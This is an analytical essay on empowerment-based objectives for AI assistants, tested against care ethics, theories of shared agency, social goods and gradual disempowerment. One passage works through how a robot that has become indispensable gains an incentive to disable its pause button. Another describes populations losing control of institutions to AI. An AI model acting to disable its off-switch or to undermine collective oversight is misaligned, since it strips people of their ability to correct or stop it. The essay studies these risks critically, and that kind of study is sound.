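This ranking protects the mother. The bits would add up to 3 both when the daughter provides all the care and when nobody does. Aggregate power is much lower when nobody does, because it depends most on the person with the fewest bits.

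But aggregate power is highest when the machine replaces the daughter, and it stays above 0.42 even if the machine is a much worse carer. The mother's power could fall from 2 bits to 0.68, or from four attainable goals to the equivalent of 1.6, before aggregate power would be higher with the daughter back. A stronger aversion to inequality, with ξ = 3, raises this threshold only to 0.95 bits, because the daughter's 1 bit is the lowest score in the original arrangement and relieving her takes priority.

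The daughter's score of 1 bit is also correct only if she would go on caring for her mother whatever else she wanted, perhaps from a sense of duty. If she would leave as soon as she had a goal that required it, she could attain any of the nine goals, and her score would be 3.17 bits. The mother's score would then fall to 0.2 bits, because the robot averages over the daughter's possible goals, and only two of them would keep her at home. The formula therefore treats the daughter's commitment as either a limit on her own power or a risk to her mother's. It can't represent a daughter who is free to leave and can be relied on to stay because she wants to, since the robot doesn't know which goal she has.

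Tronto asks who does the work, and the answer affects aggregate power in some cases but not others. Suppose a paid carer takes over from the daughter, falling from 3 bits to 1 while the daughter rises from 1 to 3. Aggregate power stays the same because the two have swapped scores. If the carer instead starts with 2 bits and loses both, aggregate power falls from 0 to −0.46. The formula therefore penalizes passing the work to someone who already has fewer options, provided that the robot includes her in the population. An assistant that scored only the family would not count her loss.

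### Looking after someone as a goal

A defender of the formula can reply that the daughter's list of goals already includes looking after her mother. A goal can specify who does the caring, so the formula shows a loss if the machine keeps the daughter from doing it.

The loss is small, though, because the Neutrality axiom gives every goal the same weight. The daughter would have nine attainable goals (3.17 bits of power) if the machine stepped aside whenever she wanted to do the caring, and eight (3 bits) if it never did. Aggregate power would be 1.47 in the first case and 1.42 in the second. The highest-scoring arrangement is therefore a machine that can do everything and lets her take over when she likes, which many families would probably choose as well. But if making room for her reduced her mother's power by more than 0.08 bits, perhaps because the machine works more smoothly alone,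 the score would be higher if the machine shut the daughter out.

A designer could give care more weight by dividing it into eight goals, such as the daughter cooking her mother's lunch, washing her hair and reading to her. The daughter who provides all the care then has nine attainable goals, and this arrangement now outranks one in which a machine excludes her, although nothing about the family has changed. Heitzig and Potham consider taking this choice away from designers by making every possible state of the world a separate goal. The result would then depend on how finely the robot's model distinguishes one afternoon of care from another.

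Their other suggestion, weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it, deals with this case better. Suppose the robot gives some weight to the daughter's wish to care for her mother and divides the rest equally among the other eight goals. Once that weight exceeds about 47%, leaving all the care to her outranks a machine that shuts her out. Equal weights would give her wish only 11%. But the robot would have to learn what she wants, and her upbringing may never have let her consider anything else, which is the problem of the Deferential Wife again.

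With suitable weights, part of Held's objection no longer applies to the formula. She says that a mother doesn't value her relation to her child in order to satisfy her own preferences. A goal in this formula is only a way the world might be, so it doesn't imply that the person wants it for selfish reasons. But the formula would still count the relationship once for each woman, as it counts the concert once for each singer in the choir.

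### Carers who want relief

Some daughters would be glad to let a machine take over the caring. Critics have called care ethics a "slave morality", Nietzsche's term for a morality in which oppressed people turn their subservience into a virtue. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they worry that women do most of the caring, often to their own economic and political disadvantage, and that praising care may help keep them in that role. A metric with a large bonus for caring relationships would be open to the same criticism. The daughter's 1 bit is useful evidence that she needs help, and a bonus might hide it.

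Care ethicists have taken this problem seriously. Kittay asks what becomes of carers' own independence when they are "mere instruments of another's independence and control". In her earlier book *Love's Labor*, she argues that society owes carers support, and proposes public funding for paid workers who look after them. In the example, sharing the work raises aggregate power from 0.42 to 1 and keeps the daughter involved. Kittay's view and the formula would both support this step, but they would conflict over the next one, in which the machine takes over the rest of the work.

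*Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about what carers want. The study recruited 298 people online who reported experience in or ties to the healthcare sector, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. Each person watched short videos of four kinds of robot and rated them on seven-point scales. The average overall ratings were high.

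| What the robot does | United States | Mexico and Chile |
|---|---|---|
| Helps patients to walk | 6.07 | 6.59 |
| Delivers supplies | 5.84 | 6.21 |
| Measures vital signs | 5.73 | 6.09 |
| Lifts patients into bed | 5.46 | 6.10 |

Ratings for whether people intended to use such robots within two years were much lower, averaging 4.3 to 4.9 in the United States and 3.5 to 3.8 in the other group. Perhaps some participants didn't expect their employers to buy one. In written answers, participants welcomed robots that would reduce their workload and prevent injuries from lifting. One pointed out that a lifting robot might save no time, because somebody would have to watch it the whole time. Many said robots should support human carers and not replace them, and some feared that staff who relied on automatic monitoring would spend less time with patients and miss signs that call for human judgement.

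These answers support sharing the work between people and machines more than they support letting machines take over. But they are weak evidence about the daughter and her mother, because the participants were health workers judging videos, and none took part as patients or relatives. A nurse who values contact with patients may also be thinking of her job, and some participants mentioned the risk of losing theirs.

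People who receive help don't always want to do without a carer. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (Jang, Carrington and Begel, 2026) analysed 90 papers on the social side of assistive technology, published between 2011 and 2025. Jang and colleagues chose these from 605 for their theoretical richness and accounts of real use, so the sample can show recurring patterns but not how common each one is. The papers tended to equate autonomy with independence, or doing things without help. But earlier research on mobility found that people sometimes considered a device more trouble than it was worth and preferred to have a carer do the task. Other studies showed that friends and relatives often did unseen work to keep running the technology that was supposed to make people independent.

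Jang and colleagues propose a different aim, relational sovereignty, which is a disabled person's recognised power to decide when to do something alone and when to do it with others, and on what terms. Suppose a man can dress in an hour with a device or in ten minutes with a carer, and the authorities withdraw the carer because he is now "independent". His individual power falls because dressing takes longer. If each ten minutes is one step and γ is 0.9, his capability to be dressed falls from 0.9 to 0.53. But if the device were as quick as the carer, his individual power would stay the same, unless the designer had listed dressing alone and dressing with help as separate goals.

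### Help with making a decision

Another kind of help improves a person's understanding of her options without changing them. Kempt, Colombo and Nagel (2024), in *Human-Machine Relations and Relational Autonomy*, describe it with a decision matrix, a table with a row for each action she could take and a column for each scenario that might occur. She fills in how good each outcome would be for her and how likely each scenario is. In their example, she is choosing health insurance for the next ten years.

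| Her choice | She has health problems (20%) | She has none (80%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium insurance | 6 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Basic insurance | 4 | 5 | 4.8 |
| No insurance | 0 | 10 | 8 |

The expected value weights each outcome by its probability, so basic insurance scores 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.8. On these numbers she should go without insurance. On an individualist view, the choice is autonomous because she supplied every number herself. Kempt and colleagues object that she may have chosen them badly. People tend to overvalue money they have now relative to health care they may need later, and they struggle to understand small risks. A doctor could correct her probabilities, friends could tell her what being ill was like, and a program could show the risks in a picture.

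Correcting one number may not change her decision. If the doctor convinces her that the risk is 40%, going without insurance still scores higher than the basic plan, 6 against 4.6. She should buy insurance only if the risk exceeds about 54%. But if talking to a friend makes her realise that the money she would save matters less to her than she thought, and the value she gives it drops from 10 to below 6, basic insurance becomes the better choice even at the original risk.

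Kempt and colleagues count such help as support for autonomy when it helps the person build the matrix and fill it in. Removing options, or changing the payoffs with rewards and penalties, does not count. Help that counts does not change her empowerment here, because she still has the same three plans to choose from. Her individual power could rise if the support made her better at choosing the plan that serves each goal she might have.

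Their distinction suits a decision aid better than it suits a family. When a mother is deciding whether to stay at home, her daughter may have to tell her that she can no longer lift her. This removes the option of staying, or makes it much worse, but the daughter isn't manipulating her mother. Carers have limits, and when they are honest about them, they will sometimes change what the other person can choose.

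Kempt and colleagues think machines can also support relational autonomy, especially when the people close to someone don't. They imagine a young pregnant woman in a very conservative community who is inclined to have an abortion and can't discuss it with family or friends. A chatbot could give her information and help her work out what she wants. But they don't count the machine as a relation like the others, and they conclude that "we should not automate our relations". The machine matches her to patterns from other people's data, which they argue is different from judging her character. It also has no interests of its own, and nobody can blame it for a mistake.

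The argument is philosophical and includes no test of any system. Its first part depends on the technology, because a machine with detailed records of one person's life over many years might respond to her individually in most ways that matter to her. The points about interests and blame would still hold for such a machine. A daughter who gives bad advice has to live with the consequences and with her mother's anger, which is part of why her mother can trust her.

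### A design proposal based on care

Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, and Caroline Green of the University of Oxford have tried to turn care ethics into guidance for AI. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* presents their six principles. Four follow Tronto closely: a system should notice people's needs, take responsibility, act competently, and adjust when people respond. The other two are solidarity and what they call symbiosis, meaning that AI should belong to its community as a shared good and should not grow beyond what the community needs. Tang and Green want many small, local systems that a community can "own, inspect, correct, and switch off," in the words of The Living Library's summary, *Civic AI*.

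Tang (2026) illustrates the approach with a Taiwanese citizens' deliberation about scam advertisements. Of the participants, 85% endorsed the main recommendations, and the rest said they could live with them. Within a year, advertisements that impersonated people had fallen by 94%. Tang attributes the fall to giving people a voice rather than to a smarter filter. The recommendations were also concrete enough to enforce, so enforcement may explain much of it.

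The proposal aims at "relational health", the upkeep and flourishing of relationships among people and between people and AI, but it doesn't offer a way to calculate it, so a designer could not use it to rank the arrangements for the daughter and her mother. But under the principle of responsiveness, somebody would ask the two women which arrangement they want and check later whether it suits them. Their answers would supply the information that a formula with equal weights on all goals leaves out. Tang and Green present their principles as a complement to technical safeguards, and the two could work together. A power score could show that the mother is losing too much, while the women themselves decide how to share the care.

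### Depending on people and depending on AI

If everyone depends on someone at times, replacing a human carer with a machine changes what a person depends on. To show what human dependence can offer, Kittay cites the comedian Richard Pryor, who said that multiple sclerosis was the best thing that had ever happened to him because he needed help to cross a room and so had to learn to trust people. Kittay also writes that her daughter Sesha gives back joy and love, though "not in the same coin" as the care she receives. A machine can help Pryor across the room, but it does not need anything he could give in return.

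Dependence on people can also be miserable. Kittay acknowledges that carers have power over intimate details of another person's life, and that it is hard to keep one's dignity while begging for help. Some people would rather be bathed by a machine than by a resentful relative. Jang and colleagues define dependence as any arrangement whose terms others impose, whether a person has human help or is alone with a system. By this definition, someone who can't manage without a service that its owner can change at will is dependent, even if she never has to ask a person for anything.

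*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists four risks in relationships between users and AI assistants: direct emotional or physical harm, fewer opportunities for personal development, exploitation of emotional dependence, and material dependence. Researchers have begun to look for signs of such dependence in chat logs. An agency metric may miss this dependence while the assistant is working, because a person who can do a lot with the assistant's help scores well even if she could do almost nothing without it.

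Dependence can also make a machine harder to switch off. In Heitzig and Potham's model with the pause button, a person has 100 bits of power from her other activities while the robot is running and 90 while it is paused. With their example values, the robot leaves the pause button working only if it expects her to press it less than about one time in eleven. If pausing the robot took away 20 bits instead of 10, the limit would fall to roughly one in twenty. A robot that had made itself indispensable would therefore have more reason to disable the button. Tang and Green, by contrast, want communities to be able to switch their systems off.

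As a remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot plan for its own failure. Its model would include a chance at every step that the robot stops working, temporarily or for good. They also suggest including a small chance that it becomes corrupted and starts to reduce people's power. A robot that allowed for either possibility would have a reason to make sure people could manage without it.

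In the example of the mother and daughter, planning for failure can reverse the ranking. Suppose that if the robot takes over all the care, the daughter moves away, and the mother has nobody when the robot fails. If the robot and the daughter share the work, the daughter goes back to doing all of it when the robot fails. With η = ρ = 1 in the long-term score, sharing scores higher once the robot's expected downtime exceeds a quarter of the future, with later steps counting for less. Heitzig and Potham recommend assuming a failure rate higher than the rate at which the robot discounts the future. If failure is permanent, the expected downtime is then about half of the discounted future or more, so the robot would share the care.

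The daughter then stays at her mother's side, but only as a backup. A second machine that was unlikely to fail at the same time would be just as good under this calculation, and the robot would again have no reason to keep the daughter there.

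## Shared goods and shared projects

A critic who wants the daughter to stay with her mother, even with a spare machine in the house, may object that the scores leave out abilities people have only together, such as singing a duet or running a household. Or the critic may object that the scores leave out goods whose value nobody can divide into individual shares, perhaps including the two women's relationship. Thakkar (2025) likewise lists shared goods and joint action as separate accounts of the common good.

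Many shared projects give grounds for both the complaint about abilities and the complaint about goods, so the two are easy to confuse, but either can be right without the other. A hundred villagers can build a dam that none of them could build alone, and the result is a hundred dry houses, which anyone can count one at a time. A language that everybody in a valley speaks needs no joint decision to keep it going from day to day, yet it is hard to say what share of it each speaker has. The complaint about abilities concerns what an agency metric is meant to measure. The complaint about goods concerns what is worth having, so it counts against a metric only when somebody uses the metric to decide what an AI system should do.

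### A table and a pair of switches

Ana and Ben stand at opposite ends of a heavy table, which moves only if both of them lift. Ana's empowerment depends on how Ben behaves. She has 0 bits if he never lifts, because nothing she does affects the table, and 1 bit if he always lifts, because she alone then decides whether it moves.

If Ben lifts half the time, Ana's action carries some information. The table never moves when she doesn't lift, and it moves half the time when she does. Her action carries the most information if she lifts two times in five. The table then moves one time in five, so learning whether it moved gives an observer 0.72 bits. Of these, 0.4 bits come from Ben's unpredictability, and the remaining 0.32 are Ana's empowerment.

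Together the two people have 1 bit in all three cases, because by choosing jointly they can either move the table or leave it where it is. If the same assumption applies to both of them, their separate scores add up to 0, 0.64 or 2 bits. The sum can therefore be lower than their joint score, or higher, as it was in Cohen's locked room.

Heitzig and Potham's robot has no information about whether Ben wants the table moved, so it assigns a 50% probability to him lifting. Ana can certainly keep the table still and has an even chance of moving it. With ζ = 2, her individual power is log₂(1 + 1/4), which is also 0.32 bits. Her score is low even though she could get the table moved by asking Ben whether he is ready.

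A better prediction of Ben's behaviour would correct the score for the table but wouldn't help in the next case. Ana and Ben are now in separate rooms and can't communicate. Each has a switch, and a lamp in the hall lights only if both switches are up or both are down. If Ben sets his switch at random, the lamp lights half the time whichever way Ana sets hers, so she has 0 bits. If she also chooses at random, he has 0 bits too. But the pair still has 1 bit, because they could light the lamp or keep it dark by choosing jointly.

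If the lamp is broken and comes on at random, nobody can control it, alone or with help, and Ana and Ben again have 0 bits of empowerment each. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula, each has −1 bit with either lamp, since each has an even chance of getting the result he or she wants. Any total that a designer calculates from the separate scores must therefore be the same for the working lamp and the broken one, whatever formula the designer uses, so a person-by-person metric can miss a joint ability completely.

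If Ana and Ben can communicate, the ability shows up in their separate scores again. Suppose Ben agrees to leave his switch up. Ana then controls the lamp and has 1 bit, while Ben, who can't predict what she will do, still has 0. The scores now add up to the right total, but all of it is assigned to Ana, even though she controls the lamp only because Ben keeps the agreement.

### What makes a project shared

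Two people may be able to move a table together without having a shared project. For example, two burglars in a dark house might lift the same table at the same moment, each unaware of the other. Philosophers disagree about what else a shared project requires.

Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, discusses small-scale joint activities in which nobody has authority over anybody else. Two people singing a duet or having a conversation are examples, but an orchestra with a conductor and a school trip led by a teacher are not. He notes that people often value such activities for their own sake as well as for their results. Butterfill quotes the conditions that Bratman considers sufficient for two people to share an intention to do something:

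1. Each intends that they do it together.
2. Each intends that they do it because of both their intentions, and by way of plans for the details that fit together.
3. Both of them know all this, and each knows that the other knows it.

The second condition excludes getting one's way by force. In one of Bratman's examples, a gangster intends that the two of you go to New York together, and plans to do so by locking you in the boot of his car. The condition also excludes Ana and Ben if she means to take the table to the garden, he means to take it to the garage, and each intends to override the other. They don't need to have settled the details, as long as each wants their plans to fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency* mentions that Bratman has to qualify the condition for competitive games, since two chess players intend to play together while each tries to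 ruin the other's plans.

Bratman also requires the partners to respond to each other as they act (*Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*). For example, when Ben reaches the stairs, Ana raises her end. All these conditions concern what individuals intend, know and do. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman argues that the capacity people use to organise their own activities over time, with a few additions, is enough to explain how they act together.

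Margaret Gilbert thinks that personal intentions leave out what the partners owe each other. In *Walking Together* (1990), she considers two people out for a walk. If one of them strides ahead without a word, the other has a right to rebuke him, and two personal goals that happen to coincide don't explain this right. Gilbert explains it by a joint commitment, in which the walkers have committed themselves as a body to walking side by side and neither can cancel the commitment alone. Such commitments are easy to make. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Shared Intentionality*, one person asks whether the other wants to do something and the other says "Sure". Each may now reproach the other for neglecting his or her part or for taking an unfair share of the proceeds.

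Gilbert, in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, adds that a shared intention can outlast the personal ones. Suppose two hikers agree to climb to the top of a hill, and one then decides to stop halfway but hasn't yet told the other. If a passer-by asks the other hiker how far the two of them intend to go, "to the top" still seems right. Bratman's defenders could reply that the hikers now only appear to share an intention. That is a plausible account of the hikers' minds, but it doesn't explain why the one who changed his mind owes the other an explanation. Gilbert accepts in her *Simple Theory of Acting Together* that everyday language may have no expression for what such a theory has to describe.

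A designer using Heitzig and Potham's formula could easily put "we move the table together" on both Ana's and Ben's lists of goals. Bratman's second condition, that the table moves as a result of both intentions, is harder to include. The description of the state would have to record what each of them intends, and the robot would need to know which goals they actually have. With this information, the robot would predict that Ben will lift, and Ana would get her full bit. Someone who accepts Bratman's account can therefore ask for a better model of individuals and their connected intentions, rather than a new kind of agent.

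Gilbert's account is harder to fit into a measure of individual power. A commitment may make Ben more reliable, and if he lifts nine times in ten when Ana wants the table moved, her individual power is 0.86 bits. It would be the same if he lifted just as often from habit, but only the commitment entitles her to complain when he doesn't lift. A designer could add "Ben keeps his word" to Ana's goals, but this would turn a right she has against Ben into a wish about how he behaves. Gilbert acknowledges that joint commitment goes beyond what she calls the "singularist" conceptual scheme.

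In *On Collective Action*, Kisolo-Ssonko prefers Gilbert's theory to Bratman's but asks how people can be autonomous when a collective will constrains them. For example, a walker who wants to go home early needs her companion's agreement. Kisolo-Ssonko proposes applying Bratman's theory of planning to the group itself. The pair's 1 bit doesn't capture this problem, because it is the same whether or not either partner is free to back out.

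### Taylor's argument for irreducibly social goods

The complaint about goods has its best-known defence in an essay by the philosopher Charles Taylor, *Irreducibly Social Goods*. Taylor opposes the assumption, common in welfare economics, that any social good is a combination of goods for individuals. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some goods are public only because nobody can in practice supply them to one person at a time.
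2. Other goods are good partly because people have them together.
3. Still others can exist only against a background of meanings, which a community maintains in its language and customs.
4. In the second and third cases, the sharing or the background is part of the good, so no other means could produce the same good, even in theory.
5. Anyone who values such a good must therefore value the sharing or the culture for itself.
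6. So nobody can divide these goods into separate goods for individuals without losing something.

National defence illustrates the first premise. A household could in theory raise an army that protected only itself (Moore, 2013, *Charles Taylor's Langue/Parole and Alasdair MacIntyre's "Networks of Giving and Receiving"*). Friendship illustrates the second, because someone who thinks she has a friendship by herself has misunderstood what friendship is.

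Taylor gives a smaller example in *Cross-Purposes*. Two neighbours are each enjoying the sunshine when one says to the other, "Fine weather we're having." She tells him nothing new, but they are now attending to the weather together. Taylor denies that attending together consists in each knowing that the other knows about the weather, because they could see each other over the fence and may have known all that before anyone spoke. If he is right, Bratman's third condition, which builds common knowledge from what each person knows, doesn't capture what happens when people share something.

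For the third premise, Taylor borrows the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's distinction between single acts of speech and the language as a system. Each sentence has its own speaker, but it has meaning only because of a system she didn't create. *Charles Taylor and the Possibility of Individualism about Identity* (Keba, 2010) quotes Taylor's contrast with Neolithic villages, which had too few workers to build pyramids. We can imagine a way around a shortage of labour, but not a way to make a pun without a language. Taylor therefore holds that cultures are worth fostering "not as contingent instruments, but for themselves" (quoted in Rothfork, *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Arguments (1995)*).

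Aggregate power gives little weight to such a good. Suppose each of a valley's 1,000 residents can attain 16 goals, one of which is to live among people who speak the valley's language. An AI system then provides teaching, medical advice and jobs only in the national language, and the valley's language dies out. Each resident loses that goal but gains five new ones, going from 16 goals to 20, or from 4 bits to 4.32, so aggregate power rises. The formula includes the loss once for each speaker, just as it would if 1,000 people who had never met each lost one goal of their own, and it has no further term for the language.

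Friendship is easier to include, because "Ana and Ben are friends" can be a goal for both of them, and it comes true for both or for neither. The formula can therefore represent that friendship takes two people. But as with the mother and daughter, it counts the friendship once for each person rather than for the pair.

It also has trouble with how long such goods last. The formula counts a goal as attained as soon as the world enters one of the right states, which works for a goal like moving a table. Adams (1988) begins his discussion of common projects with groups that have a limited purpose, such as choirs, and counts the upkeep of an institution as a common project too. He then extends the discussion to families and friendships, which have no special purpose to complete. A choir that gave one good concert and then broke up in anger would have attained the goal of a good concert. A designer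 could specify that the choir must still exist in ten years, but people who keep a friendship going aren't usually trying to make it last until a particular date.

Taylor's argument is stronger for friendship than for a particular language. It shows that people need some language to joke or argue about how to live, and the grandchildren in the valley will have one. To defend the old language, Taylor has to add that its songs and jokes are goods that exist only in it. The people who know those songs would agree, but it is less clear what their grandchildren, who never learned them, have lost.

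### Attachments, practices and dependence

Taylor's argument concerns what people value. Michael Sandel goes further and claims that some loyalties, such as those to a family or a people, are part of what makes someone the particular person she is. In *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982), he argues that John Rawls's theory of justice requires a self that is separate from all its aims and could revise any of them. Sandel calls a self with no such loyalties "less liberated than disempowered", because it would have no basis for choosing except whichever desires it happened to have.

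The person in Heitzig and Potham's formula resembles the self that Sandel criticises, because all her possible goals have equal weight. These may include both looking after her sister and cutting off all contact with her. Sandel can accept that she could do either, but he argues that an account that treats both goals as equally hers leaves out something important about her.

He also thinks friendship is a way of knowing someone. A woman who can't decide what to do may talk to a friend who understands her better than she understands herself, and together they work out what would suit her. Her ability to govern her life then depends partly on what her friend knows. A person-by-person metric can count the friend's advice as a cause of better choices, like the causes Nedelsky describes, but it assigns all the credit to the woman.

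In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre defines a practice as an established cooperative activity, such as chess, farming or medicine, with goods of its own that people can obtain only by taking part and trying to meet its standards. He imagines teaching chess to a child by rewarding her with sweets. As long as she plays for the sweets, she has a reason to cheat whenever she can get away with it. Once she enjoys the kind of thinking that chess demands, she would defeat only herself by cheating. If she wins the sweets, someone else goes without, but if she becomes an excellent player, everyone who cares about chess can benefit.

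An assistant that whispered moves to the child would give her much more control over who wins. A metric that measured her agency by wins and losses would record a large gain, although she would no longer be playing chess in the sense that mattered. The designer could include learning to play well among the child's goals, but would first have to understand the practice of chess well enough to know that this is what it offers.

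MacIntyre's later work, which Moore discusses, starts from the fact that everyone is dependent at times, as Kittay's does. People live in "networks of giving and receiving". They learn to reason for themselves only because particular others gave them what they needed, and they may later have to give far more than they received, to people who will never repay them. Checking whether each pair of people had given and received equally would not show whether such a network was working. But Moore admits that these critics of individualism have not yet produced a positive political theory, so a designer who agrees with them still has no formula to use.

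### The liberal reply

Liberals can say that friendship and language are valuable because they matter to individuals. In the version of this reply that Keba describes, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas argues that anything valuable must be valuable to someone. In his view, a group has no interests apart from those of its members, so any good a group has must ultimately be good for individuals.

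Keba points out that this objection does not apply to Taylor, who agrees that only individuals benefit. Taylor claims that nobody can understand what these goods do for individuals by looking at each person in isolation. Hoipkemier (2018) similarly says in *Ordering Common Goods* that common goods belong to individuals only as members of the group. Taylor also separates the question of how to explain social life from that of what to favour. He cites Wilhelm von Humboldt, who prized individual liberty and also thought people were deeply social.

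This answer is compatible with ethical individualism but not with Heitzig and Potham's axiom of Individualism, under which only the separate scores count. A liberal who uses Kukathas's reply to defend that axiom must therefore also argue that the separate scores already contain everything that matters to persons.

Keba also objects to Taylor's claim that culture is valuable because human agency would be impossible without it. Culture has its own conditions, including natural facts such as death, which cultures interpret but didn't invent. Keba thinks it is arbitrary to value one condition of agency and ignore the others, and that valuing all of them would give no guidance in politics. This objection weakens the part of Taylor's argument that rests on background conditions, though Taylor could answer that people have reason to protect the conditions they might lose, which include a language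 but not mortality. The objection doesn't affect friendship, because being shared is part of what a friendship is.

Amy Gutmann's *Communitarian Critics of Liberalism* (1985) replies to Sandel and MacIntyre. She argues that they present a false choice between a self with no ties and a self completely fixed by its community, although Sandel says only that community partly defines a person. Knowing one's roots also settles less than Sandel suggests. Geraldine Ferraro, the Democratic candidate for vice-president in 1984, came from a working-class Italian Catholic family, but asking who she was would not have told her what to do with her life. Gutmann also warns that settled communities have often persecuted people who didn't fit. She writes that the critics "want us to live in Salem, but not to believe in witches". Feminists have made related criticisms.

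Gutmann still thinks shared goods matter. She imagines a society where everybody respects everybody else's rights exactly, but nobody forms a friendship for its own sake or joins a union or a church. That society might be just, but it wouldn't be the best one available. She would therefore add communal values to individual rights rather than replace those rights. An AI system that followed her proposal would keep the protections that come from scoring each person separately and also account for what people share. Her proposal doesn't settle how much of a person's own power the system may give up for a shared good.

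### A society's ability to steer its institutions

Perhaps the most important joint ability is that of a population to change the course of its economy, government and culture. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could lose this ability without any AI system seizing power. People influence institutions partly by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions can't run without them. A government that depends on its citizens to pay taxes and staff its offices has a reason to keep them reasonably content. As AI systems take over the work, this reason weakens. Leaders who keep people involved anyway may lose out to competitors who don't, so the process can continue even if hardly anyone wants it to.

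Taylor describes a much older version of this concern. Machiavelli and other republican writers thought citizen armies protected freedom because they stood in the way of a despotic takeover, whereas a despot could raise money and hire mercenaries. An automated army would make a ruler even less dependent on citizens than mercenaries did.

Separate scores are poor at detecting this kind of loss. Suppose 101 people vote on two proposals, and from any one voter's point of view the others vote at random. Each voter then decides the result about 8% of the time and has about 0.005 bits of empowerment over it. All 101 scores add up to 0.46 bits, but the electorate has 1 bit, since together the voters can choose either proposal. If each of the others is 60% likely to favour the first proposal, the sum falls to about 0.09 bits, while the electorate still has 1. If officials begin to ignore the vote,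 each voter's loss is probably too small to set off an alarm, but the electorate loses all its control over the result.

Heitzig and Potham's formula can rank a fixed result above a fair vote. A voter gets the result she wants 54% of the time, whichever proposal she prefers, so with ζ = 2 she has −0.78 bits of individual power. Suppose an AI system cancels the vote and always adopts the first proposal. She would be certain to get her way if she wanted that proposal and certain not to if she wanted the other, which gives her 0 bits. Every voter's score rises because the formula penalises chance and treats the wishes of the other 100 voters as chance. A model that looked further ahead might reverse the ranking, since a system that nobody can outvote could later remove many other options. But the reversal would depend on predicting those later losses, because the model would not count the loss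 of the vote itself.

Strikes are similar. One worker who stays at home can rarely force an employer to raise wages, so her score barely changes when machines become able to do her job for the length of a strike. But the workers lose their power to stop production together. Meanwhile, AI systems may give each of them cheaper goods and better advice. Person-by-person scores could then rise while the population loses its influence over institutions.

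Power can be lost without anyone else gaining it. Countries in an arms race may all prefer to stop, yet none can safely stop alone. A metric designed to detect a winner would detect none, and each country would still have many options of its own. The countries lack a way to make an agreement and check that everyone is keeping it.

Organisations that help people act together therefore matter a great deal. Unions, churches and local newspapers have given citizens a common voice, but when membership means only paying a monthly fee, members get little practice in making decisions together. Gutmann thought in 1985 that controlling large companies and bureaucracies would require new institutions, such as workplace democracy and citizen review boards. Such institutions would preserve people's ability to act together even if they did little to raise any one member's agency score.

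They also show why a score for the whole population could mislead in the opposite direction. The adults of a country could in theory all refuse to use AI systems tomorrow, and a formula that assumed perfect coordination would count that as a power they had for as long as they lived. Ana and Ben can coordinate by asking each other whether they are ready to lift. How much ten million people can do together depends on whether they have some way to learn what the others want and to trust them to act on it.

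## Formulas that score pairs and groups

A designer who accepts that separate scores leave something out can try to capture it with another formula. Yang and colleagues trained an assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, which covers more people but still scores each of them alone. Other formulas measure how much one agent affects another, or what several agents can do as a unit.

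### Transfer empowerment

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, define transfer empowerment as the most information that one agent's actions can carry into what another agent later perceives:

T(Ana → Ben) = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here A stands for Ana's actions and S for what Ben perceives afterwards. Ordinary empowerment is calculated the same way, except that S is what Ana herself perceives.

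Salge and Polani wanted a substitute for Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which tell robots to protect people, obey them and preserve themselves. They proposed that a robot should maintain the person's empowerment, its own empowerment, and the transfer from the person to the robot. A robot scored only on the person's empowerment has no incentive to return once it is too far away to help or hinder her, because small movements don't change its score. Rewarding transfer keeps the robot where she can affect it, which may be across the room if it can see her.

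In one simulation, the robot shuts down whenever the person comes within a set distance. Transfer is highest in a ring around her, because there she can stop the robot by stepping towards it. The robot's own empowerment begins to drop in the same ring. Salge and Polani conclude that control over something two agents share is limited, and that a robot should usually maximise the person's influence on it rather than its own influence on her. In another, the robot copies the person's movements, which raises transfer wherever it can see her. The score doesn't depend on which response the robot gives, as long as the response is reliable. With reliable responses, a person could learn what each gesture does and use it as a command.

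In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020) measured an agent's influence on what the other agent does next instead of on what it perceives. If Ana pushes Ben, she changes what he perceives whether or not he pays attention to her. To change what he chooses to do, she needs him to notice and respond.

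This version detects one-sided influence, which the individual scores miss. When the Deferential Wife books whichever of four restaurants her husband names, 2 bits pass from his actions to hers. If nothing she does changes what he asks for, no bits pass the other way. But 2 bits also pass from a woman to her carer when the woman can't speak and the carer reads in her face which of four things she wants. The number would be the same if the carer consistently misread her, always running a bath when she wanted music and bringing a meal when she wanted company. Requiring influence in both directions doesn't solve this, because two feuding neighbours who always retaliate also respond to each other very reliably.

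Van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this limit in a later version of the work, *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions with the Social Intrinsic Motivation*. The measure does not account for whether a reaction is any good, and they add it to an ordinary reward for completing a task and rely on that reward to select useful reactions.

Van der Heiden and colleagues wanted to fix a common fault in programs that learn together, where each adapts to its partner's habits and fails when the partner changes. In their 2020 experiments, one program, the speaker, was given the identity of a target landmark and sent symbols to another, the listener, which had to go there. With three landmarks and three symbols, the transfer reward made almost no difference. The listener reached the target in 91.1% of runs, compared with 92.0% under a standard method. In a harder version with six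 landmarks, five symbols, and obstacles that only the speaker could see, the transfer reward raised success from 40.5% to 61.1% and cut the share of runs with a collision from 49.4% to 31.1%. The measure can therefore help partners coordinate on a goal that someone else has already set.

### Companions and bullies

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, combined transfer with two ordinary empowerment scores to control a companion in a computer game. The companion chooses the action with the highest expected value of

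0.5 × (player's empowerment) + 0.2 × (companion's empowerment) + 0.3 × (transfer from companion to player)

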